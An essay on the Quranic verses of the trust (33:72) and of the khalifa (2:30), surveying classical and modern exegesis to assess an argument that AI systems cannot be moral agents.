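# Human vicegerency and the Quranic trust as grounds for denying moral agency to AI

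## The two verses and the argument built on them

The Quran describes human beings as bearers of a trust (amana) from God (33:72) and as khalifa on earth (2:30). English translators often render khalifa as "vicegerent", an old word for someone who governs on a ruler's behalf. Muslim scholars have long used both verses to explain what sets humans apart from other creatures and what humans owe to God.

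More recently, some Muslim writers have brought the verses to a question about artificial intelligence (AI): could a machine be a moral agent, something that acts rightly or wrongly and answers for it? They think not. On their account God gave that position to humans, and an AI system can only be a tool that humans use in their stewardship of the earth. Wan Ismail and Berghout (2025), in *Al-Istikhlāf Framework in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, start from the human being as God's servant and khalifa, and hold that humans have moral and spiritual dimensions that algorithms cannot replicate. (Istikhlaf is the act of appointing a khalifa.)

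### The offer of the trust

The verses about the trust close chapter 33, Al-Ahzab ("the Confederates"). Just before them, God warns believers not to behave like the people who slandered Moses, tells them to speak what is right, and promises a great triumph to whoever obeys God and his Messenger. So obedience is already the topic when 33:72 begins. In that verse, God offered the trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, but all three feared it and refused to take it on. The human being bore it, and the verse calls the human being indeed unjust and ignorant. In verse 73, God will punish hypocrites and polytheists, men and women alike, and will turn in mercy to believing men and women. Mustafa Khattab's translation, which quran.com prints under *Al-Ahzab 33:73*, links the two verses with "so that", which makes judgment part of the purpose of the trust.

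The verse does not define the trust, and exegetes, the writers of Quranic commentary (tafsir), disagree about what it is. The verse mentions that the human being bore the trust, but not that God offered it to him. A report from Ibn Abbas, a cousin of Muhammad and an early authority on the Quran, supplies the offer. In the version that *Al-Ahzab 33:73* quotes from the fourteenth-century exegete Ibn Kathir, God first offers the trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, then tells Adam that they could not bear it.

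Commentators differ on how the heavens, the earth and the mountains could decline the trust. According to the *Tafsir al-Jalalayn*, a short fifteenth-century commentary that Hadith Unlocked reproduces in English, God gave them comprehension and speech for the occasion. Abul A'la Mawdudi, a twentieth-century South Asian exegete, leaves the matter open in his commentary, which is included in Alim's *Surah 33. Al-Ahzab*. He writes that the exchange may have taken place, since things that look deaf and lifeless to humans may not be so to God, or that God may be speaking allegorically, as if the Himalayas stood on one side and a man five or six feet tall on the other.

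Mawdudi then expands the allegory into a scene in which God announces that he wants to give some creature the freedom to obey him or rebel. He will hide himself from that creature, give it great abilities and authority over countless other things, and call it to account at an appointed time. One huge creation after another asks to be excused. Finally the small, frail human being volunteers, hoping for the highest office in God's kingdom if it passes the test.

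Two details of the wording affect how a reader pictures the human role. The first is the verb hamala, "to bear". In the notes to his 1930s English translation, which Alim reproduces, Abdullah Yusuf Ali says that most commentators take the verb in its ordinary sense of carrying or undertaking. Some take it to mean carrying off, as an embezzler carries off money left in his care. On that reading, the human being accepted the trust and betrayed it. Yusuf Ali thought the result was the same under both readings, with some people proving false and facing punishment while others keep faith and receive mercy.

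The other detail is the closing description, zalum and jahul, intensive forms of the Arabic words for "unjust" and "ignorant". This seems an odd way to describe someone who has just accepted a burden that mountains feared. *"Oppressed" and "Ignorant", praise or condemnation of man?*, a study of more than 150 commentaries, found ten proposed meanings for the first word and fourteen for the second. Most commentators read the description as a reproach, though some later ones read it as praise. The study itself takes the words to name natural human features, as neither praise nor reproach, and holds that humans accepted the trust in order to get free of injustice and ignorance. Khattab's translation narrows the reproach by adding objects in brackets, so that humans are wrongful to themselves and ignorant of the consequences.

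### The announcement to the angels

The second passage, near the start of chapter 2, Al-Baqara ("the Cow"), recounts a conversation between God and the angels. *Adam and the names* (Hussain, 2024) gives a literal translation, in which God tells the angels that he is going to put a khalifa in the earth. They ask whether he will put someone there who will spread corruption and shed blood, while they praise him and declare him holy. God answers that he knows what they do not know.

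God then teaches Adam "the names, all of them", shows the angels the things or persons named, and challenges them to give the names. They reply that they know only what God has taught them. At God's command, Adam tells them the names, and God reminds the angels that he knows what is hidden in the heavens and the earth, and what they have been hiding. In 2:34 God orders the angels to bow down before Adam, and all do so except Iblis, the Quran's name for Satan, who refuses out of arrogance.

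God never denies the angels' charge. As Hussain points out, the Quran uses the angels' phrase about bloodshed later in the same chapter (2:84) to describe what some people went on to do. Both passages, then, give human beings a distinction and, almost at once, describe their bad character.

It is less clear how the naming scene answers the angels. Western scholars have usually connected it with Genesis 2, where Adam names the animals, and on that view Adam shows the angels that he knows more than they do. Hussain finds this unsatisfying for two reasons. First, God supplies the names in the Quran, so the scene would show that the angels' knowledge is limited and that Adam depends on God, but not that Adam deserved anything. Second, the Arabic pronouns for whatever God displayed are masculine plurals, which normally refer to rational beings rather than animals.

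Early exegetes knew about the pronouns and suggested that Adam learned the names of the angels, of every kind of thing, humans included, or of his own future descendants. Hussain prefers the descendants. On this reading, the angels' accusation may be true of some of them, and God replies by showing the angels all of them. The twentieth-century Tunisian exegete Ibn Ashur thought that merely learning what creatures are called would not make Adam worthy of being khalifa, so he read the verse as saying that God gave Adam the ability to use language. The choice of reading matters for any argument that humans hold their position because of something they can do, since Ibn Ashur's reading ties that position to an ability much more closely than Hussain's does.

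### Terms the argument needs

In everyday use, an amana is something that one person leaves in another's keeping. *Sura 33 Aya 72* on al-quran.info reproduces Yusuf Ali's account, in which the trustee is expected to use the thing as the owner wishes, but there is a trust only if the trustee is able to use it otherwise. On this account, a person can entrust savings to a neighbour, who could spend them, but not to a safe.

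Khalifa comes from a root associated with coming after or standing in for someone. The translation in *QS 2 Q 2:30–39* uses "deputy", and Alwani uses "representative" in *Transforming the Self, Family and Society through a Qur'anic Ethos*, though many exegetes understood the word as "successor". Khilafa is the office or condition of being a khalifa.

Taklif is God's imposing of duties on someone, with reward and punishment attached. A person under taklif is a mukallaf. Jurists ask who has duties now. WikiShia lists the general conditions as sanity, puberty and the ability to perform the duty, so a small child is not yet a mukallaf. Theologians asked what a being must be like for God to oblige it at all. Abd al-Jabbar, a theologian of the rationalist Mu'tazilite school writing around the year 1000, required someone "capable, knowledgeable, cognizant, living, and willing". *Kalām, Humans and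 AI* (2026), an article from the American University of Sharjah on kalam (Islamic rational theology), quotes this definition and his reason for it. He held that God imposes an act only on someone who can produce it, knows how to carry it out, and can make it happen in one way rather than another.

The modern debate adds three terms that are easy to confuse. Moral agency is the ability to act rightly or wrongly and to answer for it. An adult who finds a wallet in the street and keeps the money has done wrong, and other people can fairly blame her because she is a moral agent. A being has moral standing if others owe it consideration for its own sake, whether or not it is a moral agent. A dog that takes a sausage is not guilty of theft, but a person who kicks the dog for fun wrongs it. Legal personality is recognition by a legal system as a holder of rights and duties. A company has legal personality,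 so it can own a van, sign a lease and lose a lawsuit, although it has no feelings.

The argument about AI concerns moral agency. Someone could accept its conclusion and still wonder whether an AI system could suffer, or whether a court should let one hold property. Islamic law also connects the trust to something like legal personality, through a concept that Hanafi jurists call dhimma, but that is a separate inference from the same verse.

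### The argument in six steps

Put in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The trust that God offered in Quran 33:72 is moral responsibility.
2. Human beings bore the trust, and they are God's khalifa on earth.
3. Nothing else bore it.
4. A being has to bear the trust in order to be a moral agent.
5. An AI system is not human and did not bear the trust.
6. So an AI system is not a moral agent.

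The conclusion follows from steps 4 and 5. If every moral agent bears the trust and no AI system bears it, then no AI system is a moral agent. Steps 1 to 3 support steps 4 and 5. Equating the trust with moral responsibility makes it plausible that a moral agent must bear it. The claim that only humans bore it lets a writer infer that a machine did not bear the trust because it is not human.

The Quran says that the human being bore the trust, that the heavens, the earth and the mountains declined it, and that God announced a khalifa on earth. This wording directly supports parts of steps 2 and 3. The rest of the first four steps is interpretation, some of it very widely shared.

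Respected commentaries support interpreting the trust as moral responsibility (step 1). The *Tafsir al-Jalalayn* explains the trust as prayer and other duties that people are rewarded for performing and punished for neglecting. Mawdudi explains it as being answerable to God for how one uses free choice and the powers that come with it.

Step 2 also depends on reading two distant passages together. The word khalifa does not occur in 33:72, and amana does not occur in 2:30–34. Mawdudi says that the Quran uses amana in 33:72 and khilafa elsewhere for the same position. Akram Nadwi, a contemporary scholar, interprets the trust as the responsibility of khilafa in *The Meaning of "Indeed, We Offered the Trust to the Heavens and the Earth"*. Alwani combines the passages into a single story, in which God makes humans his representatives and wants them to accept the trust voluntarily. Reading the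 khalifa as humanity in general, and reading humanity as the deputy of God in particular, are further interpretive choices.

Step 3 goes beyond the verse, which says only that the heavens, the earth and the mountains refused the trust. Yusuf Ali extends the refusal in his notes on Alim, where he takes these three to stand for God's creatures other than man.

Step 4 mixes interpretation with philosophy. The Quran has no term that exactly matches "moral agency", and taklif, the nearest idea in Islamic theology, includes duties of worship as well as what a secular philosopher would call morality. *Kalām, Humans and AI* comes close to this step when it reports that the theologians tied agency to the human being as a mukallaf, a responsible subject with reason and intention.

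Step 5 is the first step about machines. An AI system is plainly not human, but the claim that it did not bear the trust can mean two things, depending on how literally one reads the scene. Mawdudi thought it possible that God summoned humankind in some existence before this life and that humankind agreed to the burden there. If so, bearing the trust was an event, and AI systems did not take part in it. If the scene is allegorical, bearing the trust is more like a condition that humans are in, and the claim is that machines are not in that condition. Writers who argue for the second version usually point to something that machines lack. *Kalām, Humans and AI* names soul, spirit, intention and reason in the full theological sense, and limits its verdict to AI systems "so far" and as far as present developments indicate.

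The claim that AI can only be a tool of human stewardship goes further than step 6, because something can lack moral agency without being simply a tool, as a dog does. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) describes the power of people who build AI as a trust and engineers' work as a form of khilafa. But it says jurists still have to examine whether AI systems are mere tools or have features that call for new treatment in Islamic law.

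## What the trust was

Step 1 of the argument equates the trust with moral responsibility, but the dictionary entry is not enough to establish whether that is right. Lane's Lexicon, under *أَمَانَةٌ*, gives trustworthiness, faithfulness and fidelity, which are qualities of a person, whereas the verse describes something that God could offer and a creature could carry. The Quran also uses the word broadly elsewhere. In *Merekonstruksi Etika Kecerdasan Buatan Melalui Nilai Ihsan dan Amanah dalam Al-Quran*, Abu Bakar, Hussin and colleagues (2025) counted six places where amana appears and sorted them into five themes, ranging from human responsibility and leadership to ordinary transactions.

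Exegetes have mostly taken the trust in 33:72 to be one of four things: religious duties, honesty with what other people leave in one's care, reason or free choice, or, in some Shia commentary, God's guardianship. They also disagree about whether God really made the offer, and about what the human being did in "bearing" the trust. What a machine would need to bear the trust depends on which of these readings one accepts.

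### Duties with reward and punishment

Most commentators think the trust is the set of duties God imposes on people. IslamQA, a Sunni question-and-answer site, lists Ibn Abbas and five other early authorities for this view and refers readers to the commentaries of al-Tabari (died 923), al-Qurtubi (died 1273) and Ibn Kathir. WikiShia's *Al-Amana Verse* also cites Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (died 1210) for it and adds that the Shia commentator al-Tabrisi agreed.

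The evidence is largely reports of what early Muslims said, and they differ. Ibn Kathir gathers them in his commentary, translated in *Quran 33:72 Surah Ahzab ayat 72 Tafsir Ibn Katheer in English*. In one report Ibn Abbas said the trust was obedience, and in another he said it was the obligatory duties. Qatada, an early exegete, listed religion, duties and prescribed punishments. Zayd ibn Aslam listed prayer, fasting and the full wash that Islamic law requires after sexual impurity. Ubayy ibn Ka'b, a companion of Muhammad, counted a woman's chastity as part of the trust.

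The Arabic text of Ibn Kathir in *How Man bore the Amanah* gives a reason why a duty as seemingly small as the wash belongs to the trust. It comes from Abu al-Darda, another companion, who said that God had trusted human beings with nothing else in their religion. He probably meant that nobody else can check whether it was done. A neighbour can see whether a man comes to the mosque, but not whether he washed first or ate alone at noon during the fast. If that is right, the short lists contain duties that believers must be trusted to carry out unchecked, which is close to the everyday meaning of a trust.

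Ibn Kathir thinks these views are compatible because they all amount to taklif. Taklif covers fasting and washing as well as lying and stealing, and the person under it answers to God. The English translation renders it as "responsibility", which sounds like moral responsibility in general and so makes step 1 of the argument about AI seem to follow immediately. But a being could conceivably answer to other people for its conduct without being under taklif. The commentaries therefore support the claim that the trust includes moral responsibility, which is weaker than the claim that the two are the same.

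Ibn Kathir's reconciliation works well for the reports he quotes. Ubayy says only that chastity is "part of" the trust, so he is giving an example, and the other lists are easy to read the same way. Verse 73 also supports the reconciliation, because one would expect punishment and mercy to follow an offer of duties. In the best-known report, Adam asks what the trust involves, and God tells him that he will be rewarded if he does good and punished if he does evil. That exchange is not in the Quran, and Ibn Kathir notes a broken chain of transmission behind one similar report, but the connection with verse 73 does not depend on the exchange.

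### Deposits and promises

Some reports explain the trust in terms closer to property left with someone for safekeeping. Ibn Kathir takes one of them from al-Tabari, who traces it through the companion Ibn Mas'ud to Muhammad. According to this report, death in God's cause wipes out every sin except a breach of trust. On judgment day God tells a man who kept someone's property to hand it over, and the man asks how he can, now that the world has gone. God sends him to the pit, where he finds the property at the bottom, just as he remembers it. He carries it on his shoulder up to the edge of hell, slips, and falls after it for ever. In the report, prayer, fasting, ablution and speech are also trusts, but deposits are the gravest.

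This sense has support in Quran 4:58, where God commands people to return trusts to their owners. In *The Meaning of "Indeed, We Offered the Trust to the Heavens and the Earth"*, Akram Nadwi begins with a similar definition of amana, as fulfilling and safeguarding rights, before turning to khilafa.

In one version, the trust is a person, Adam's son Abel. WikiShia cites al-Tabari's commentary for a story in which Adam, before leaving to walk around the Kaaba, asks the heavens and the earth to look after Abel. They refuse, but Cain agrees and then kills him. On this reading, "unjust and ignorant" clearly describes Cain. But God makes the offer in the verse, not Adam, so the story is hard to accept as an explanation of the wording.

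Ibn Kathir also quotes a saying of Muhammad, reported by his companion Hudhayfa, in which amana plainly means honesty. Muhammad says it lies deep in the human heart but will one day disappear. A man will fall asleep and lose it, keeping only a trace like the blister left by a hot coal. People will go on buying and selling, but so few will be honest that others will remark that a certain tribe has one trustworthy man.

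In this saying people can lose the trust and remain human. They cannot lose taklif in this way, since a dishonest trader still has duties and still faces punishment for neglecting them. So the word "trust" covers both an obligation and the virtue of keeping it, and Ibn Kathir discusses both under the same verse. A writer who argues that all humans bear the trust has to mean the obligation, because many humans lack the virtue.

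### Reason and free choice

Mystical writers have proposed that the trust is reason, free will or knowledge of God, and WikiShia cites the Persian mystics Nasafi and Rumi as examples. *Al-Muntakhab*, a short modern commentary, says that the trust brings both obligations and an expectation of "knowing and reasoning, of feeling and thinking".

Mawdudi argues that free choice brings accountability because humans did not get their freedom and powers by their own efforts. His reading explains the fear in the verse better than interpreting the trust as reason alone, since it is not obvious why a mountain would fear being able to think. In Mawdudi's scene, the heavens and mountains fear being free to disobey and then suffering for it, so they ask to remain God's powerless servants.

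This family of readings is appealing because humans have reason and choice, which mountains seem to lack. The duties reading also presupposes both, as Abd al-Jabbar's conditions for taklif show. But saying that reason is the trust differs from saying that one needs reason to bear it. An accountant needs arithmetic to look after a client's money, but what the client entrusts to the accountant is the money. If reason is only a qualification for bearing the trust, something could reason as well as any human without having been entrusted with anything.

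### Divine guardianship

According to WikiShia, Shia exegetes have long identified the trust with wilaya, the guardianship and authority that belong to God. In Shia belief, God confers wilaya on Muhammad and on the Imams, the line of leaders that begins with Muhammad's cousin and son-in-law Ali. The exegetes rely on sayings of the Imams about 4:58, the verse about returning trusts to their owners. In these sayings, the owners are the Imams, and each Imam hands the office to the next.

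An unsigned essay, *the trust al amana in qur and wilaya* (2010), describes how al-Tusi, an eleventh-century Shia jurist and exegete, explained the trust as taklif. He knew that some read the trust in terms of wilaya but saw no need to equate the two, because taklif already includes the duty to acknowledge whoever holds wilaya. On his view, then, Shia and Sunni readers can agree that the trust is taklif while disagreeing about which duties it includes.

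Tabataba'i, the twentieth-century Shia exegete, takes the trust to be the wilaya (guardianship) of God himself, and the wilaya of Muhammad's family to be an instance of it. People reach it through right belief and right action, and God takes charge of the affairs of those who do. *Concept of Divine Trusteeship in the Trusteeship Verse* draws on him to argue from verse 73, which divides people into hypocrites, polytheists and believers. The trust must therefore be something that can divide people in this way, which rules out many of the proposed meanings.

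I think this argument works against the view that the trust is reason alone, since a hypocrite may reason just as well as a believer.

It weakens the duties reading much less. Ibn Kathir explains the three groups by how they respond to their duties: hypocrites pretend to have faith because they fear the believers, polytheists openly reject it, and believers obey.

*Explanation of the Divine Trust* adds an objection that it attributes to Tabataba'i and the seventeenth-century philosopher Mulla Sadra. They object that earlier commentators, in proposing meanings for the trust, forgot that a trust has to be returned safely to its owner. But Sunni exegetes hold that people do return this trust by carrying out God's rulings, much as they would return a deposit.

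### Whether God really made the offer

Many of the early reports describe an actual conversation. In a version from Muqatil ibn Hayyan, the heavens tell God that they lack the strength for the trust but still obey him. Mujahid, a pupil of Ibn Abbas, has them say that they already carry the stars and the inhabitants of heaven, want no reward, and will take on no duty. In Ibn Zayd's version, which Ibn Kathir again takes from al-Tabari, they say that they are subject to God's command and want neither reward nor punishment.

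These reports explain that the heavens could refuse God without disobeying him because he was making an offer. Ibn Abbas adds that they declined out of respect for God's religion, because they feared they might fail to live up to it.

Other exegetes doubted that there was any conversation. Coşkun's (2016) study of al-Zamakhshari's commentary on the verse, *Zemahşerî Tefsirinde Emanet Âyeti*, traces the figurative reading to al-Zajjaj, al-Maturidi and al-Nahhas, who all died between 923 and 949. Al-Zamakhshari (died 1143) later argued for it at length, and it became widely accepted among later commentators. Coşkun considers al-Zamakhshari's case stronger than its rivals but thinks it leaves some questions without a good answer.

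WikiShia lists another possible reading, in which the "offer" is a comparison of weights and the trust is heavier than the heavens, the earth and the mountains. Tabataba'i holds a view of this kind. He compares God's guardianship with the nature of the heavens and the earth and concludes that they have no capacity for it, while humans do.

This dispute matters to the argument about AI. On the literal reading in the *Tafsir al-Jalalayn*, God gives the heavens, the earth and the mountains comprehension and speech for the occasion, and they consider the terms and refuse. They can understand an obligation at that moment, but they still do not bear the trust, because they did not accept it. On Tabataba'i's reading, "refused" means "could not". The mountains lack the trust because of what they are like, and no acceptance or refusal took place.

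Readers learn less from the image if it is purely figurative. If its point is that the burden would frighten a mountain, it shows them that their duties are serious, but not which features of a mountain disqualify it or whether something else might qualify.

A mystical passage in *How Man bore the Amanah* gives a different account, in which Adam takes a trust that God did not offer him. God offers it to the heavens, the earths and the mountains, and they refuse. When Adam puts out his hand, a voice tells him that the trust "is not being offered to you". He takes it anyway, because he is already burnt with love and "someone burnt can only receive". The passage is devotional and shouldn't be used as the basis for a legal rule, but it does fit the verse, which doesn't mention any offer to the human being.

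### "Bore", "unjust" and "ignorant"

If "bore" means "undertook", commentators have to explain why the verse goes on to criticise the one who undertook the trust. The *Tafsir al-Jalalayn* says that Adam wronged himself by what he took on and did not know the responsibility that came with it. The *Tanwir al-Miqbas*, a commentary attributed to Ibn Abbas, says much the same and also records the view that his wrong was eating from the tree. According to a report from al-Tabari, after accepting the trust, Adam sinned in less than the time between afternoon and nightfall.

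Others apply the words to people in general. Ibn Kathir says that humans accepted the trust despite being weak, ignorant and unjust, and makes an exception for those whom God helps. Mawdudi limits the description to people who live as if accountable to no one.

In the minority reading, "bore" means "betrayed". This explains why the verse calls humans unjust, since betraying a trust is plainly unjust. WikiShia cites one of al-Tabrisi's commentaries for this reading.

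However, the Arabic uses the same verb for the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refused to "bear" the trust. If bearing it means betraying it, then they refused to betray it. They would already have held the trust and been faithful to it, perhaps by obeying God, as they promise to do in Muqatil's report. The verse would then set humans apart by their failure, and step 3 of the argument, that nothing else bore the trust, could not show that nothing else holds it. This reading is hard to reconcile with the statement that God "offered" the trust, and most commentators do not adopt it, but anyone who relies on step 3 still needs to reject it.

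Tabataba'i thinks the words "unjust" and "ignorant" help explain why humans could bear the trust. As *the trust al amana in qur and wilaya* summarises him, only a being that can become just and knowledgeable can be unjust and ignorant, which is why nobody would call a mountain unjust. Humans start without justice and knowledge but can acquire them through God's guardianship.

Some mystics go further and read both words as praise. They say the human being is "unjust" because he goes beyond every limit, and "ignorant" because he has forgotten everything except God. This reading seems strained, since both words are ordinarily terms of blame and the next verse is about punishment.

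### What a non-human would need

The table shows what each account of the trust would require of a machine or any other non-human. The last row concerns the literal offer, which can be combined with any account of what the trust contains.

| What the trust is | Who holds this | What a non-human would need |
|---|---|---|
| Duties with reward and punishment | Ibn Abbas, al-Razi, Ibn Kathir, al-Tusi | To be under God's commands, able to keep or break them, and open to reward and punishment |
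| Deposits and promises | Ibn Mas'ud's report, which ranks deposits as the gravest trust | To have something in its care and be able to keep faith or break it |
| Reason or free choice | Nasafi and Rumi; Mawdudi, who adds accountability | To reason, and to be able to choose disobedience |
| God's guardianship | Tabataba'i | To be capable of faith and of growing in justice and knowledge |
| Whatever Adam or humankind accepted when God offered it | Reports from Ibn Abbas and Muqatil ibn Hayyan | To share in that acceptance, or to receive an offer of its own |

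If the trust is reason or free choice, whether an AI system can hold it depends on what the system can do and what counts as reasoning or choosing. The fact that the system is not human does not settle the question. Capacities also matter if the trust is understood as a deposit. People already leave money and private records in the care of software, but on Yusuf Ali's account a trustee must be able to use what is entrusted against the owner's wishes. Whether an AI system can do this depends on the system.

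Guardianship also depends on a capacity, the capacity for faith, but this one is much harder to detect. It is not clear what would count as evidence that a machine could have faith rather than only produce the words of someone who has it.

The duties reading raises the questions of whether a system can understand a command and act otherwise, and whether God has placed it under obligation. The first is again a question about capacities, but an engineer could not test the second. A Muslim would look to revelation for that answer, and 33:72 does not mention beings that did not yet exist. The verse does not mention jinn either, though they have duties in Islam, so a creature's absence from the verse cannot by itself show that the creature has none.

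Reading the acceptance as a single event would exclude AI most firmly, because no AI system was there. But no one alive today remembers being there, so this reading needs an account of how the acceptance applies to people born later. Adam may have accepted on behalf of his descendants, or all of humankind may have accepted in an earlier existence, as Mawdudi thought possible. In *The Notion of Dhimma*, a thesis on how jurists used such verses, Güleçyüz (2019) pairs 33:72 with 7:172, which describes a covenant that she places before human life in this world.

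On either version, a newborn child has a share in the trust because it is human, and an AI system has none. This would exclude AI however capable it became, so a writer who relies on this argument need not show that machines lack reason or intention. Capacities still matter for humans, though, since a newborn is not yet a mukallaf.

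## Whether khalifa means successor or deputy of God

Step 2 of the argument about AI includes the claim that humans are God's khalifa on earth. Whether Quran 2:30 supports this depends on what khalifa means. In that verse, God tells the angels that he is about to put a khalifa on earth, which could mean either a successor to someone else or a deputy who would act there on his behalf. Translators who write "vicegerent" have chosen "deputy", and their readers may not notice the choice.

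### The root and the Quran's other uses

*The Representative Of Allah On Earth*, a Shia text, illustrates the root kh-l-f (to come after) with 19:59, in which an evil generation comes after better ones and neglects prayer. That generation merely comes later and holds no office. Moses uses a verb from the same root when he leaves his people for some days and tells his brother Aaron to take his place among them. Moses is still alive and in charge, so Aaron is his deputy. *Imam al-Mahdi, the Khalifah of Allah* (2016) cites this story together with a remark by the theologian Ibn Taymiyya (died 1328) that Muhammad never left Medina without appointing a khalifa over it.

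In ordinary use, *khalifa* can mean either successor or deputy. A dictionary definition quoted by the historian Liew (2012) in *Writing Away the Caliph* lists "successor", "substitute", "proxy" and "deputy". A successor takes over a place that someone else has left, whereas a deputy acts for someone who keeps their own authority and can revoke the deputy's.

The Quran has the singular khalifa twice and its two plurals, khulafa and khala'if, seven times.

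| Verse | Word | Who it refers to | What the verse adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30 | khalifa | Adam, or humankind | The angels expect corruption and bloodshed |
| 38:26 | khalifa | David | God tells him to judge truthfully and not to follow desire |
| 7:69 | khulafa | The people of Ad | They came after the people of Noah |
| 7:74 | khulafa | The people of Thamud | They came after Ad |
| 10:14 | khala'if | People living after earlier nations perished | God wants to see how they will act |
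| 10:73 | khala'if | Noah and his companions in the ark | The others drowned |
| 6:165 | khala'if | The Quran's hearers | God tests them by what he has given them |
| 35:39 | khala'if | The Quran's hearers | Unbelievers bear the cost of their unbelief |
| 27:62 | khulafa | The Quran's hearers | God answers the desperate and removes evil |

In 7:69, 7:74, 10:14 and 10:73, a later people has replaced an earlier one, so "successors" is the natural translation. The verses addressed to the Quran's hearers are more ambiguous, because "khulafa of the earth" could mean people who inherit the earth or people who run it.

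None of the nine verses contains the phrase "khalifa of God". Shavarani's *Überprüfung der Lehre des Gottes Kalifen in Anbetracht des Umweltschutzes*, a German-language article on the doctrine and environmental protection, notes that exegetes, theologians and mystics regard the human being as God's deputy on earth although the phrase is not in the Quran. The absence of the phrase doesn't settle whether khalifa means God's deputy. A king who announces that he is appointing a deputy in a province doesn't need to say whose deputy it will be. But this comparison only works if the hearers already understand the word as "deputy".

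The Quran's description of David is the best evidence that khalifa can mean something like "deputy of God". God makes him a khalifa on earth and, in the same verse, tells him to judge between people. Judging is a ruler's work, and David does it under God's orders.

Monthly Renaissance's *The Baseless Doctrine of Vicegerency of Man* uses the same verse, 38:26, to argue against the idea that all humans are God's deputies. If everyone is God's khalifa, it is unclear why God would single out David, or why he would promise khilafa to believers, who would have had it since birth. In 24:55, God promises to make those who believe and do good deeds successors, or rulers, on earth, as he did with people before them. Defenders of universal deputyship could answer that David received a special share of something everyone has. He may have, but nothing in 38:26 suggests it.

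The same article also argues against "successor" on the grounds that Ad cannot have succeeded Noah's people, since Ad lived many centuries later in another part of the Arabian peninsula, and other nations rose to power in between. This objection seems too strict, because the verse puts Ad "after the people of Noah", and one people can come after another without immediately taking over its land. Still, the objection suggests a meaning between the two usual ones, in which khulafa are people to whom God gives power for a time. This would fit David and the promise in 24:55 without making anyone God's deputy.

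### What the earliest exegetes thought

Wadad al-Qadi, a historian of early Islam, examined the oldest commentaries in a 1988 article, *The Term "Khalīfa" in Early Exegetical Literature*. The word's meaning also mattered politically, because the title "caliph" is the same Arabic word. The Umayyad caliphs, who ruled from 661 to 750, could have supported their rule by citing a verse in which God himself appoints a khalifa.

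Liew reports in *Sunni Tafsīr Commentaries on the Qurʾanic Term Khalīfah* that al-Qadi found exegetes such as Mujahid (died 721), Muqatil ibn Sulayman (died 767) and Sufyan al-Thawri (died 777) generally made no great effort to help the Umayyads through their interpretations of khalifa. They took the khalifa to be Adam and humankind in general, who had replaced the jinn or the angels on earth.

Afif and Setiawan (2026), in *Eco-Relational Khalīfah*, instead cite al-Qadi's article for the claim that early exegetes who understood khalifa as authority were closely attuned to the politics of their time. This is compatible with Liew's summary if Afif and Setiawan mean only the exegetes who read the word that way. Liew's summary matters more for step 2 because it shows that some of the earliest known readers of 2:30 thought humans had replaced earlier inhabitants.

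The idea of earlier inhabitants also helps explain how the angels could know, when they questioned God, that a creature who did not yet exist would shed blood. According to the *Tafsir al-Jalalayn*, the jinn had lived on earth first and behaved corruptly, until God sent angels to drive them away to the islands and the mountains. Having seen this, the angels expected the new inhabitants to behave the same way.

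Other exegetes thought that the succession is among humans. Asked whether man is God's deputy, the Muslim scholar Rabbani quotes Ibn Kathir's explanation that people succeed one another, "generation after generation", and adds that they are not successors of God, "May Allah forbid". This reading fits the plural verses well, but it is slightly awkward in 2:30, where the word is singular and the first human being has no earlier human to succeed. Ibn Kathir therefore reads the verse as referring to Adam's whole line. The angels seem to understand it that way too, since they predict bloodshed and Adam himself sheds no blood in the story.

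### How "deputy of God" entered the commentaries

Liew's 2016 article *The Caliphate of Adam* examines the major Sunni commentaries chronologically, from al-Tabari in the tenth century to Ibn Kathir in the fourteenth, and compares their vocabulary with that of theologians and jurists writing about the caliphate. Scholars before Liew had mostly asked what exegetes in general thought khalifa meant, which made it hard to see when a particular meaning appeared.

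Al-Tabari brought the political caliphate into the explanation of the verse about Adam. Liew reports his explanation that the supreme ruler has the title khalifa "because he replaces the one who was before him". Khalifa still means successor here, but most later commentators, including al-Tha'labi (died 1035), al-Mawardi (died 1058) and al-Wahidi (died 1076), built on this reference to a head of state.

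"Deputy of God" (khalifat Allah) was already a title of the caliphs, but Liew finds that exegetes did not use it to explain 2:30 until the twelfth century. From then on, al-Baghawi, Ibn al-Jawzi, al-Razi and al-Qurtubi stressed that Adam was God's deputy in carrying out his rulings, commands and punishments. These are largely the duties by which theologians and jurists defined a caliph. Al-Mawardi had written both a commentary on the Quran and one of the best-known legal works on the caliphate, so the vocabulary could easily have passed from law into exegesis.

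Al-Qurtubi, who lived through the Mongol sack of Baghdad in 1258, which ended the Abbasid caliphate there, connected 2:30 most closely with the political caliphate. He called the verse the basis for appointing a ruler whom people must hear and obey. He then inserted a full legal discussion of the caliphate, with the qualifications a candidate needs and arguments against the Shia view of the Imams. Ibn Kathir later copied a shortened version, although he leaned towards reading the khalifa as humankind in general.

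Ibn Atiyya, an exegete from Muslim Spain who died in 1147, openly objected to reading "deputy of God" into the Quran.

In Liew's account, the exegetes shared a language with people who wrote about government, and some of it ended up in their commentaries. He does not accuse them of distorting the verse to please a caliph, which he thinks would have ruined their reputations as scholars. But his explanation creates a similar difficulty to propaganda for anyone who treats "deputy of God" as the plain meaning of 2:30, because readers who knew Arabic well commented on the verse for centuries without explaining it that way. A late reading may still be right, and exegetes could combine it with the older one. The *Tafsir al-Jalalayn*, for example, explains khalifa as someone who will act for God in carrying out his rulings, and a line later it tells the story of the jinn.

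### From the ruler to the whole species

The medieval deputy mainly had authority over other people. Al-Qurtubi's ruler settles disputes and applies the law, a role that has little need for a theory of humankind's position in nature. The idea that every human being is God's deputy, with authority over the rest of creation, has a partly separate history.

Fritz Steppat, a German historian of the modern Middle East, traced the history of the words khalifa and khilafa in a 1989 essay, *God's Deputy*. According to Abd al-Ghaffar Makkawi's preface to the Arabic edition of Steppat's essays, he followed the words from al-Tabari to Ali Shariati, the twentieth-century Iranian thinker, and welcomed the variety he found as evidence that the Quranic text can be interpreted in many ways. Afif and Setiawan draw on Steppat for a more critical account. They argue that by the late nineteenth century the deputyship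 had widened to include dominion over everything non-human, giving humankind roughly the same position over nature that a caliph had held over his subjects.

The paper illustrates the result with four influential modern commentators, two Shia and two Sunni. The Iranian commentator Makarim Shirazi acknowledges that exegetes disagree about whom humans represent, but concludes that they represent God. He holds that the earth and everything in it are under human control. The Lebanese commentator Muhammad Jawad Mughniyya applies khalifa to Adam and all his descendants, and thinks that the universe exists for the human being as khalifa.

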